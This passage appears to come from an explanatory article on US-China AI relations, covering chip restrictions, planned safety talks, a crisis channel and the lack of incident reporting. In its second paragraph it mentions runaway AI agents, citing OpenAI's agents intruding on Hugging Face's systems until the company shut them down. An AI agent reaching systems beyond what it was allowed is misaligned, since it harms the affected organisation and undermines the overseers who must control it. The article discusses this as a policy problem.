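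The Chinese account of the meeting also promised greater cooperation on AI. But Washington had tightened chip restrictions days earlier, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. The two leaders expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

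A working channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche asking how either government could show that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack. If American agents did to a Chinese data centre what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, the Chinese government would see what Hendrycks and colleagues would expect of a state sabotaging its rival. A phone call would not prove that the attack was unintended, but like Roosevelt's letters to Stalin, it could include details that the other side could check, such as which systems the agents had reached and when the company had shut them down.

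The governments may not have those details to share. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, no American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. In China, several agencies share responsibility for AI, and some lack the technical skill to judge the most advanced models. The article recommends that the two countries focus on making the channel work. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, wants to know how the agreement defines an incident and who will answer at each end.

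A treaty with limits and inspections seems a long way off. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that any kind of arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. If he is right, a sudden Chinese advance that surprised American officials might endanger the talks just when they would be most useful.
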